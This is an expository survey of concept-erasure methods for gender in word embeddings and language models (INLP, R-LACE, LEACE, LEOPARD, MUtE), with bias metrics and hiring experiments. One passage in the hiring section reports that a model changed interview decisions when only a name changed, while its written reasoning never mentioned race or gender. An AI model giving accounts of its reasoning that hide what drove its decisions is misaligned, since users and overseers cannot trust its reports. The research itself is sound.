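### Removing more components

If removing one direction is not enough, one can remove several, as Kresin and colleagues did in June 2026. The first principal component of the differences between the words in their gender pairs accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%. Only the first component had more than a negligible effect on direct bias.

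Removing any single component barely changed the WEAT scores, and removing more of them lowered the scores unevenly. Kresin and colleagues conclude that associative bias is spread over many dimensions. The uneven decline can be explained more simply. WEAT compares words along the difference between the average female and average male attribute words, and this difference has a part along each component. Some parts widen the gap between the two target sets and others narrow it, so removing a component can raise or lower the score.

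Words also moved steadily further from their original positions. This is unavoidable, because removing another component changes every vector that has a nonzero value along it. The damage is hard to judge because Kresin and colleagues plot normalised curves, which show the shape of each change but not its size. A rise in WEAT that looks large on such a plot could be tiny. They also ran no clustering test and trained no classifier, so it is still unclear whether removing ten components makes the old labels any harder to predict than removing one.

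## Erasure defined by what a classifier can recover

Hard debiasing removes a chosen direction from the word vectors. Researchers can also start from a label, such as whether a word originally leaned masculine or feminine, and change the vectors until classifiers can't recover it. Success then doesn't depend on a list of gender pairs, but researchers have to decide which classifiers to guard against.

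Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave an early definition in *Null It Out*. A set of vectors guards a label against a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class can predict the label from the vectors more accurately than always guessing the most common label. The label is linearly guarded if this holds for the class of all linear classifiers.

### Train, delete, repeat

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then subtracts from each word vector its projection onto the classifier's weight vector. This is Schmidt's vector rejection with a learned direction in place of "she" minus "he". The classifier now gives every word the same score, but another classifier can often still predict the label from the remaining dimensions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier, removes its direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better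 than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 150,000 most common words in a set of GloVe embeddings. They projected the words onto "he" minus "she" and labelled the 7,500 with the most masculine projections and the 7,500 with the most feminine. They added 7,500 words with projections close to zero and held back 30% of the combined set for testing. Before INLP, a linear classifier told masculine from feminine words with 100% accuracy, as expected when the labels come from a projection. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%. Agreement with human ratings on SimLex-999, a standard test of word similarity, rose from 0.373 to 0.489, so the deletions did not visibly harm the words' ordinary meaning.

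Learned directions also worked better than chosen ones. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the differences between the words in each of the ten usual gender pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. This comparison may favour INLP, because a classifier for three labels has three weight vectors, so each round could delete up to three directions, or thirty in total.

The results on Gonen and Goldberg's tests were mixed. The overlap between k-means clusters and the old labels fell from 100% to 0.31%, and the three name associations were no longer statistically significant. But the correlation between a profession's old projection and the gender lean of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. These results are consistent because k-means with two clusters divides the words with a straight boundary, and INLP is designed to stop such boundaries from recovering the labels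 but does nothing specific about neighbours.

A small neural network still recovered the label with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better than guessing on the same vectors, so the failure of one non-linear classifier is weak evidence that others will fail.

### A game between two programs

INLP deletes the direction that the current classifier uses. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* presents a method, R-LACE, that looks instead for the deletion that leaves the best remaining classifier as weak as possible. One program chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier to make its loss small. A second program chooses an orthogonal projection $P$, which may delete up to $k$ dimensions, to make the same loss large:

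$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\;\sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\;\theta^\top P x_n\right) .$$

Here $x_n$ is a word's vector, $y_n$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a loss such as that of logistic regression. The two programs take turns making small improvements. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the search difficult, so R-LACE also lets $P$ range over such averages. In practice, the search ends close to a projection.

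On GloVe, with the labels from the INLP study, deleting a single direction took linear classifiers from perfect accuracy to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20 directions. Deleting between one and ten principal components of the gender-pair differences, as in the 2016 approach, made no significant difference. The effect sizes on WEAT, with first names as the gender words, follow the same order. Each method deleted one direction:

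| Association | Original | Principal component | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and arts | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

R-LACE roughly halved each association. The p-values rose to between 0.062 and 0.073, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But each test uses so few words that this does not show the associations are gone. The similarity ratings fell only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.392.

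The results for principal components are surprisingly weak. Ten components of ten differences should span the same space as the differences themselves, and deleting those differences had lowered accuracy to 80.7% in the INLP study. The later program may not have centred each pair separately. If so, its components largely missed the gender direction, and the comparison understates what the 2016 approach can do.

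Two non-linear classifiers, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a network with one hidden layer, could still recover the label from vectors treated with R-LACE, both with more than 90% accuracy. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* therefore repeats the INLP study's advice to pass such vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network.

### Why one direction is enough

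Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a label is linearly guarded exactly when the words with each label have the same mean vector. With two labels, the difference between the means is a single vector, so deleting its direction is always enough. This explains why R-LACE needed only one direction. The same would be true of any two labels in any table, so R-LACE's success with one direction is not a discovery about how GloVe stores gender.

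The proof uses a definition based on loss instead of accuracy. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty according to how wrong it is. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the losses used by logistic regression and support vector machines are all convex. Belrose and colleagues call a label linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss.

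Suppose first that the feminine and masculine words have the same mean $\mu$. A linear predictor gives the word $x$ the score $b + w\cdot x$. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the feminine words is at least the loss at their average score (Jensen's inequality), and that average score is $b + w\cdot\mu$. The masculine words have the same average score. Writing $z$ for the label, we get

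$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+w\cdot x,\;z)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+w\cdot\mu,\;z)\right] .$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every word the same score. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

Now suppose that the means differ. Let $z$ be 1 for feminine words and 0 for masculine ones, and let $p$ be the share of feminine words. If logistic regression ignores the vectors, its best guess is to give every word the probability $p$ of being feminine. At that point, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is

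$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-z)\,x\right] = -\,p(1-p)\,(\mu_F-\mu_M) .$$

This is not zero, so moving the weights slightly towards $\mu_F-\mu_M$ lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess. The label is therefore not guarded.

Belrose and colleagues also give a four-point example that helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds. We can label the points with occupations. The first coordinate is 1 for health care jobs and −1 for other jobs. The second coordinate equals the first, plus 1 if the job leans feminine or minus 1 if it leans masculine. This puts "nurse" at (1, 2), "surgeon" at (1, 0), "hairdresser" at (−1, 0) and "mechanic" at (−1, −2).

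The feminine mean is (0, 1) and the masculine mean is (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. But the best classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives exactly 1 for feminine jobs and −1 for masculine ones. INLP deletes the direction of this classifier's weights, (−1, 1). This moves "nurse" to (1.5, 1.5), "surgeon" to (0.5, 0.5), "hairdresser" to (−0.5, −0.5) and "mechanic" to (−1.5, −1.5). The means still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension. Deleting the second coordinate instead would have guarded the label in one round and kept the information about health care.

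INLP's mistake is the one that Yao and colleagues warn against, treating a classifier's weights as though they were a difference between word vectors.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

Any linear map that sends the difference between the means to zero guards the label. Among these maps, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) moves the words least, measured by average squared distance.

The method first whitens the space so that the words spread out equally in all directions. For the four occupations, subtracting the first coordinate from the second does this. The method then deletes the difference between the means with an orthogonal projection. Finally, it reverses the whitening, which here means adding the first coordinate back to the second.

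| Word | Original | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened (LEACE) | Orthogonal projection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| surgeon | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| hairdresser | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| mechanic | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both methods erase the label completely, since "nurse" and "surgeon" end up at the same point, as do "hairdresser" and "mechanic". The average squared distance the words move is 1 with LEACE and 2 with orthogonal projection alone. LEACE moves them less because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, so LEACE can restore part of the deleted coordinate from information unrelated to gender.

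With two labels, the three steps combine into one formula. Let $\Delta=\mu_F-\mu_M$, let $\mu$ be the mean of all the words, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which we assume is invertible. Then

$$r(x) = x-\frac{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\;\Delta .$$

LEACE moves every word along $\Delta$, the difference between the means. How far it moves each word depends on $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, which is, up to scale, the weight vector of a linear discriminant classifier.

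If an invertible matrix $A$ changes every word vector $x$ to $Ax$, then $\Delta$ becomes $A\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. All the $A$s in the fraction cancel, leaving $r(Ax)=A\,r(x)$. Stretching the table and then erasing therefore gives the same result as erasing and then stretching. Orthogonal projection does not have this property, as the stretched table with "teacher" showed. Here it gave LEACE's answer from the whitened coordinates and the result in the last column from the original ones.

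LEACE also makes the smallest change under any inner product. For any inner product, there are axes for which the total squared movement is a weighted sum of the squared movements along each axis. LEACE minimises each term separately, so the weights make no difference. Guarding a label determines which direction must be removed, but not the subspace on which the words should land. Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projection because it moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace may require less total movement.

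The difference matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method that also guards the label. Deleting the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69. Because both methods remove the same linear information about the labels, Belrose and colleagues attribute the extra error to damage to other information. (The orthogonal method also lacked LEACE's adjustment for the mean, which may explain part of the gap.)

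Unlike orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen vectors. It increases the length of "surgeon" from 1 to 1.41. In some language models, the lengthening built up across layers until the numbers overflowed, so Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with orthogonal projection whenever the total spread grew.

Newer methods still build on LEACE, but there are sensible goals besides moving words as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the label but preserves the covariance between the vectors and another label that a system needs to predict. If every word's label is known, as it can be for a fixed vocabulary, a smaller change than LEACE's is generally possible. Shifting all feminine words by one fixed amount and all masculine words by another can make the two means equal without changing the differences within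 either group.

### When equal means are not enough

Suppose the masculine words are at −2 and 2 on a line, and the feminine words are at −1 and 1. Both means are 0, so the label is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave the words where they are. But the absolute value is 2 for every masculine word and 1 for every feminine word, so it separates the two groups perfectly. A neural network can compute the absolute value with just two hidden units. One outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs.

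A linear rule can do better than chance here too. Calling every word above 1.5 masculine gets three of the four words right and misses only the one at −2. This is compatible with the theorem because accuracy counts every mistake the same, while a convex loss penalizes a score more the further it is on the wrong side. This rule puts −2 on the wrong side by 3.5 and gets 2 right by only 0.5. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero when a word's score is at least 1 on the correct side and increases steadily from there. The average hinge loss is 1.375 for the score $x-1.5$ and 1 for a constant score of 0. Training with a convex loss would not choose the threshold rule, but a program that directly searched for the most accurate threshold would find it.

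The label in this example is therefore guarded under the 2023 definition, which uses loss, but not under the 2020 definition, which uses accuracy. The reverse can happen when masculine words outnumber feminine ones in every part of the space. Always guessing "masculine" may then be the most accurate rule even though the means differ, in which case the label would be guarded under the 2020 definition but not the 2023 one.

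*Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one group's members above another's. Suppose three masculine words score −1, −1 and 2, and three feminine words all score 0. The means are equal, but the feminine word scores higher in two thirds of the masculine–feminine pairs. A program that ranks or shortlists items by a linear score could therefore still treat the groups differently after LEACE.

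A label guarded across a whole vocabulary can still be recovered within part of it. Among the positive numbers in the first example, the masculine word is at 2 and the feminine word is at 1, so a simple threshold separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be hidden across all professions but still recoverable among nurses. Linear guardedness also does not ensure that "nurse" is equally close to "she" and "he", as hard debiasing does, because it concerns the averages of groups and not individual words.

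### Guarding against every classifier

To keep non-linear classifiers from recovering gender too, an eraser must give masculine and feminine words the same distribution, not just the same mean. In the example with −2, −1, 1 and 2, replacing each number with its sign does this. One masculine and one feminine word end up at −1, and one of each at 1, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can survive perfect erasure, and which data allow it. Before erasure, a number drawn from the example carries two bits of information. One bit is the label, and the sign preserves the other, which is the most any perfect eraser could keep. In general, if the original vector determines the label, perfect erasure must remove at least as much information as the label contains.

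The number of bits preserved does not measure how much meaning is preserved, however. Merging 2 with −1 and −2 with 1 would preserve as many bits as using the sign, and merging "nurse" with "mechanic" would preserve as many as merging it with "surgeon". *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) notes that infinitely many erasers are equally good by this standard, so a method needs another principle to choose a sensible one.

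A fixed vocabulary poses another problem because the class of all possible classifiers includes a lookup table that memorises the label of every vector. This table would recover no gender information only if masculine and feminine words shared every vector in the same proportions after erasure. "Nurse" would need exactly the same vector as some masculine word, which is undesirable. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, training a classifier on some words and testing whether it can predict the labels of others.

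Erasure and preservation also conflict when the label is correlated with something worth keeping. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that an erased vector keeps as much information as possible if it is independent of the label and if, together with the label, it is enough to reconstruct the original perfectly. Their proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the label. This assumption fails if jobs that involve caring for people lean feminine, because whether a job involves caring is then a clue to the label. In that case, no method can preserve all the information about caring while erasing all the information about the label.

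Belrose and colleagues conjectured that erasing a label so that no non-linear classifier can recover it, without damaging other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a label is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the vectors could contain the label in encrypted form. Researchers have still made progress against the classifiers they can train.

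Saillenfest and Lemberger (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) proposed LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the distributions of the labelled groups match. It measures the difference between the distributions by comparing the average similarity of words within each group with that of words from different groups. The similarity function falls off with distance, and with this kind of function the measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A version called cascaded LEOPARD first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the label.

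They tested it on 21,996 GloVe words labelled masculine, feminine or neutral, alongside two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which transform the vectors with neural networks. The classifiers were also neural networks. Neighbour overlap is the share of a word's nearest half of the vocabulary that stays in that half after erasure, so random vectors would score 0.50. The last column gives the correlation with human similarity ratings.

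| Method | Masculine or feminine predicted correctly | Neighbour overlap | Similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, 75 dimensions kept | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Cascaded LEOPARD reduced the classifier's accuracy to near chance, but it deleted 175 of the 300 dimensions. Chance alone would give an overlap of 0.50, so the overlap of 0.76 means that only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance remained. R-LACE deleted one dimension and barely affected similarity ratings, so most of this loss comes from guarding against non-linear classifiers.

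MUtE, the method in Saillenfest's 2026 paper, tries to avoid that problem by reshaping the space instead of deleting dimensions. It predicts each word's label, then rotates and reshapes the words with each predicted label until every group forms the same bell-shaped cloud. If the groups overlap, some words will be mislabeled and transformed the wrong way, so erasure can't be perfect. Even so, in tests on GloVe and three other datasets, the classifiers' accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the most common label.

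MUtE barely changed GloVe's correlation with human similarity ratings, which went from 0.70 to 0.71. But words kept only 19% of their closest neighbours (the nearest 1% of the vocabulary), compared with 13% under FaRM and 10% under KRaM. Some of this loss is intended, since many close neighbours shared a gender lean that the method was supposed to hide. Losing four fifths of them would still matter to anyone who uses the embeddings to find related words. The comparisons with earlier methods are rough, because KRaM's correlation with the similarity ratings was 0.58 in the 2025 study and 0.33 in the 2026 one.

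Most recent work has moved to the vectors inside language models. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses LEACE to equalise the groups' means, then deletes the two directions in which their spreads differ most. The deletion targets cases like the masculine words at −2 and 2 and the feminine words at −1 and 1, where the means agree but the spreads do not. *MANCE* then repeatedly trains a non-linear classifier and changes the vectors to make the classifier fail, moving each vector only in directions in which nearby natural vectors already vary. Avitan and colleagues expect this restriction to protect other information.

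*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much useful information is lost as erasure gets stronger, and finds a better trade-off in more capable language models, whose vectors keep different concepts further apart. Simai and colleagues report an even better trade-off with a network trained to meet the two conditions in their proof. However, the proof applies to a network that meets those conditions exactly, which training does not guarantee. For an actual set of erased vectors, the evidence that the concept is gone is still that the classifiers tried so far have failed to recover it.

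## What removal changes in systems that use embeddings

Whether a classifier can recover gender from a vector matters mainly because other programs use such vectors to make decisions. The best-known test of those decisions uses a large set of short web biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Each comes with the person's profession and a label of male or female. A program predicts the profession from the text, much as a recruiting tool might when searching for candidates.

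### Guessing professions from biographies

The studies that introduced R-LACE and LEACE both ran this test. BERT turns each biography into one vector, the researchers erase gender from the vectors, and logistic regression predicts the profession. To measure bias, they compare how often the classifier recognises the women and the men in a profession $y$:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat y = y \mid y,\ \text{female}) - P(\hat y = y \mid y,\ \text{male}) ,$$

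where $\hat y$ is the classifier's guess. Researchers call this the gap in true-positive rates. If the classifier recognises 65% of female surgeons and 80% of male ones, the gap for surgeons is −0.15, and a recruiter who relies on it will overlook more of the women. To get one figure for all professions, the researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. They also correlate each profession's gap with its share of women. A high correlation means that the classifier favours women in professions where women are common and men where they are rare.

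*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports these results. "Frozen" means that BERT had only its general training, and "fine-tuned" means that it was also trained to predict professions.

| Vectors | Gender predicted correctly | Profession predicted correctly | Overall gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
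| Frozen, R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 | 0.794 |

Deleting one direction from frozen BERT left linear classifiers unable to predict gender better than always guessing the more common one, which would be right 53.5% of the time. But the gap shrank by only a quarter, and deleting 99 more directions hardly reduced it further. In fine-tuned BERT, the gap fell by 0.006, less than it varies between training runs.

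The researchers also trained BERT against an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's final accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. The gap was no smaller than in ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

The same test in *LEACE* initially gave more encouraging results. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, and the overall gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The 0.084 figure therefore presumably comes from a classifier trained before the erasure, although the description of the experiment suggests otherwise. When the classifier is retrained after erasing, as it was in the R-LACE experiment, the two methods give similar results. R-LACE shrank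 the gap by 25% and LEACE by 20%.

### Why the gap outlives the prediction

Linear erasure makes the average vector of all the women equal to that of all the men. Within a single profession, where the gap is measured, the two averages can still differ.

After gender is linearly erased from embeddings, women and men can still differ on average within a profession. In a simple case, they must differ if the vectors are to remain useful for predicting profession. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. If erasure made the average nurse vector the same for women and men, at $n$, and the average surgeon vector the same for both, at $s$, then the average over all women would be $0.8n+0.2s$, and over all men $0.2n+0.8s$. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so $n=s$. But then no linear classifier could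 learn to tell nurses from surgeons. If one still can, women and men must differ on average within at least one of the two professions.

With many professions the algebra is less strict, but erasure still does nothing to make women and men alike within each profession, and their biographies also differ. If female surgeons' biographies mention children's hospitals more often, and a classifier has learned to associate children's hospitals with nursing, it will misclassify some of those surgeons even without any information about their gender. A classifier fitted before the erasure may have relied on the deleted direction and lost some of its bias with it. A classifier refitted afterward can learn to use the clues that remain, which would explain why the gap rose from 0.084 to 0.158. Anyone who erases gender from a table and then trains a new classifier on it is in the same position as with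 the refitted one.

### Do bias scores predict biased programs?

If erasing gender changes decisions so little, a low bias score for an embedding may also be a poor guide to bias in the programs built on it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by dropping stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together after training. For each version, they computed WEAT scores and trained a complete program that used the embedding.

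One program resolved coreference, which means it worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. A biased program is right about this sentence more often than about the same sentence with "she". Other programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and the researchers compared how well these programs detected abuse of different groups.

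Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT had no consistent relationship with application bias. In coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. The training method could also reverse the bias. Before any adjustment, precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

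Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected methods that delete a gender direction to change WEAT scores without changing how applications behave, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that words keep their old neighbours after debiasing. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test any of these methods.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT and the coreference test had not correlated because they used different words. The WEAT lists cover careers, mathematics, science and the arts, while the coreference test uses occupations such as physician and secretary. They therefore computed WEAT with the occupations from the coreference test, on 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

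| Application | Correlation with WEAT, usual word lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech against men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The coreference result is striking, but the matched lists changed both how bias was measured and how the embeddings were adjusted, because Katô and Miyao used an expanded version of each list for the adjustment. With the matched lists, they moved the same occupations that both tests examine, so the two scores would be expected to rise and fall together. With the usual lists, the adjustment may not have moved most of those occupations. For hate speech, matching barely helped, perhaps because a hateful word alone does not make a tweet hateful.

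A low WEAT score does not guarantee that a system using the embedding is unbiased, even when the score and the system's bias are strongly correlated. In one study, a coreference program using an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Results for language models are similar. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a bias score that had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared when the score was computed on a different dataset ($r^2 = 0.025$). *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same measure for a pretrained model and for its behaviour on a task, and finds that bias carries over from one to the other. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) objects that the early negative results come from static embeddings and from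 tasks quite unlike today's automated decisions. That objection is fair, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still warns that a model's bias score can change while its behaviour stays the same. So far, bias scores have predicted a program's bias when both were measured with almost the same test, and have otherwise been unreliable.

### When the sentence says "she"

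Because BERT's vectors depend on the sentence, the vector for "plumber" could become more feminine in "She is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using a Dutch BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 books. They fitted a support vector machine to the vectors of words like "king" and "queen" in context, and took its weights as the gender direction. The classifier was about 92% accurate on such words. The best single coordinate reached 77%, but leaving it out made almost no difference, so the model did not encode gender in just one coordinate.

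They then built 5,148 sentences on the pattern "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the vector for the profession fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. It did in 82.5% of the sentences that fitted the labour statistics and in 43.7% of those that went against them. Dutch has feminine forms for many professions, such as "directrice" for a female director. In sentences about women in mostly male professions, the feminine forms fell on the feminine side 83% of the time, while the neutral forms did so only 9% of the time.

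The results are even starker if one asks how often a neutral form lands on the feminine side, whoever the subject is:

| Profession, neutral form | Subject is a woman | Subject is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly female profession | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male profession | 9% | 7% |

The subject of the sentence made almost no difference. The exact percentages are less certain because the printed formula for the score omits the classifier's constant term, so zero may not be the true boundary. But a misplaced boundary would affect both columns in the same way.

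This small model was trained on about 26 million words, and larger ones may use context better. The vector for "plumber" also doesn't have to encode the plumber's gender, since the model can still get it from the vector for "woman". The experiment shows that the model's profession vectors don't reflect a clear cue, but Klein and colleagues tested no translations or decisions, so it doesn't show whether the model's output would reflect that cue.

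### Editing gender inside hiring models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested decisions by giving large language models real résumés from information technology and asking whether to invite each candidate to an interview. They showed the models each résumé with different names and pronouns, so any difference in the answers had to come from the candidate's apparent race or gender.

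All prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple prompts, this kept bias close to zero. When a prompt also included a real company's description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and were generally smaller for gender than for race. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

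To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks estimated a gender direction and a race direction at every layer of four open models, using a separate set of artificial examples. They subtracted the average vector for one group from the average for the other, divided each coordinate by its typical spread, and scaled the result to length one. Then they changed every vector $v$ that the model computed while it read the résumé:

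$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - m)\,u .$$

Here $u$ is the direction and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. If the male average is 2 and the female average is 6, every vector's projection becomes 4. Plain deletion would set the projection to 0, a value that may rarely occur in the model. That could be why plain deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also had some side effects. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

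| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for the smaller Gemma-3 model. Even if being male and being White each lowered a candidate's interview rate by the full 12 points, and the edit raised everyone to the rate for Black women, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edit seems to have also made this model more lenient towards all candidates.

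The edit also doesn't fully erase gender. Because of the division by spread, the direction it neutralises is generally not the difference between the two averages. For example, if the averages differ by (3, 1) and the typical spreads are 3 and 1, the scaled direction is (1, 1). After the edit, the averages still differ by (1, −1), so by the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear classifier could still do better than guessing.

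Most of the gap in the biographies remained after complete linear erasure, while the gap in the hiring test almost vanished even though erasure was incomplete. The design of the tests probably explains the difference. Two copies of one résumé differ only in the name and pronoun, so gender can affect the decision only through the model's response to those few words, whereas biographies of real women and men differ in many other ways. *PopResume* (2026) criticises résumé tests because inserting a gender into a résumé breaks the natural links between gender and the rest of its content.

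*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models can infer gender from résumés without names, largely from hobbies and activities. Karvonen and Marks tested a similar indirect cue for race, membership in the alumni networks of historically Black colleges, and found that their edit reduced that bias too. They did not run a comparable test for gender. They also describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. It removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

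Later studies confirm that the bias is often the reverse of the old stereotype. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models. The only one from 2023 favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while significant gaps in later models favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all models preferred women. It also cites a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how the task and the job advertisement are worded.

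Nobody could have predicted a preference for women in computing jobs from a table in which "computer programmer" lies closer to "he" than to "she". The later training that turns a language model into an assistant can change what the model does with an association it learned from text. Directions inside a model can still affect hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a direction for expertise that changes hiring rates when researchers push a model along it, though without significant differences between demographic groups.

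### Blinding a system or teaching it to act fairly

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were already sceptical of debiasing when they introduced WEAT. They called it fairness through blindness, because it changes the information a system has without changing how the system acts on it. People can know that most nurses are women and still treat a male nurse fairly, but a program that has lost this fact can't use it to answer a question about the labour market. Blindness may not produce fairness either, since prejudice can return through other clues, as it seems to in the biographies. Ideas of what is fair also change over time, and the altered vectors don't change with them.

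Bolukbasi and colleagues granted that gender associations can be useful statistics in some applications, but they recommended erring on the side of neutrality because programs might amplify stereotypes. Their case is strongest for static embeddings. The publisher of a word table can't control the programs that use it, and most of those programs have no separate stage where someone could train them to ignore gender. A neutral default protects people the programmer never thought about, and anyone who needs the associations can still download the original. It also sacrifices little performance, because hard debiasing changed scores on the standard tests only slightly.

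The hiring experiments are evidence against relying on instructions alone. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, one of which forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as harming them, and realistic details undid their effect. Training has not solved the problem either, if the 29 models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* are typical. The study found that alignment training shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher odds of hiring, and that of disability towards lower odds. Training therefore changed who benefits rather than teaching the models to disregard these attributes.

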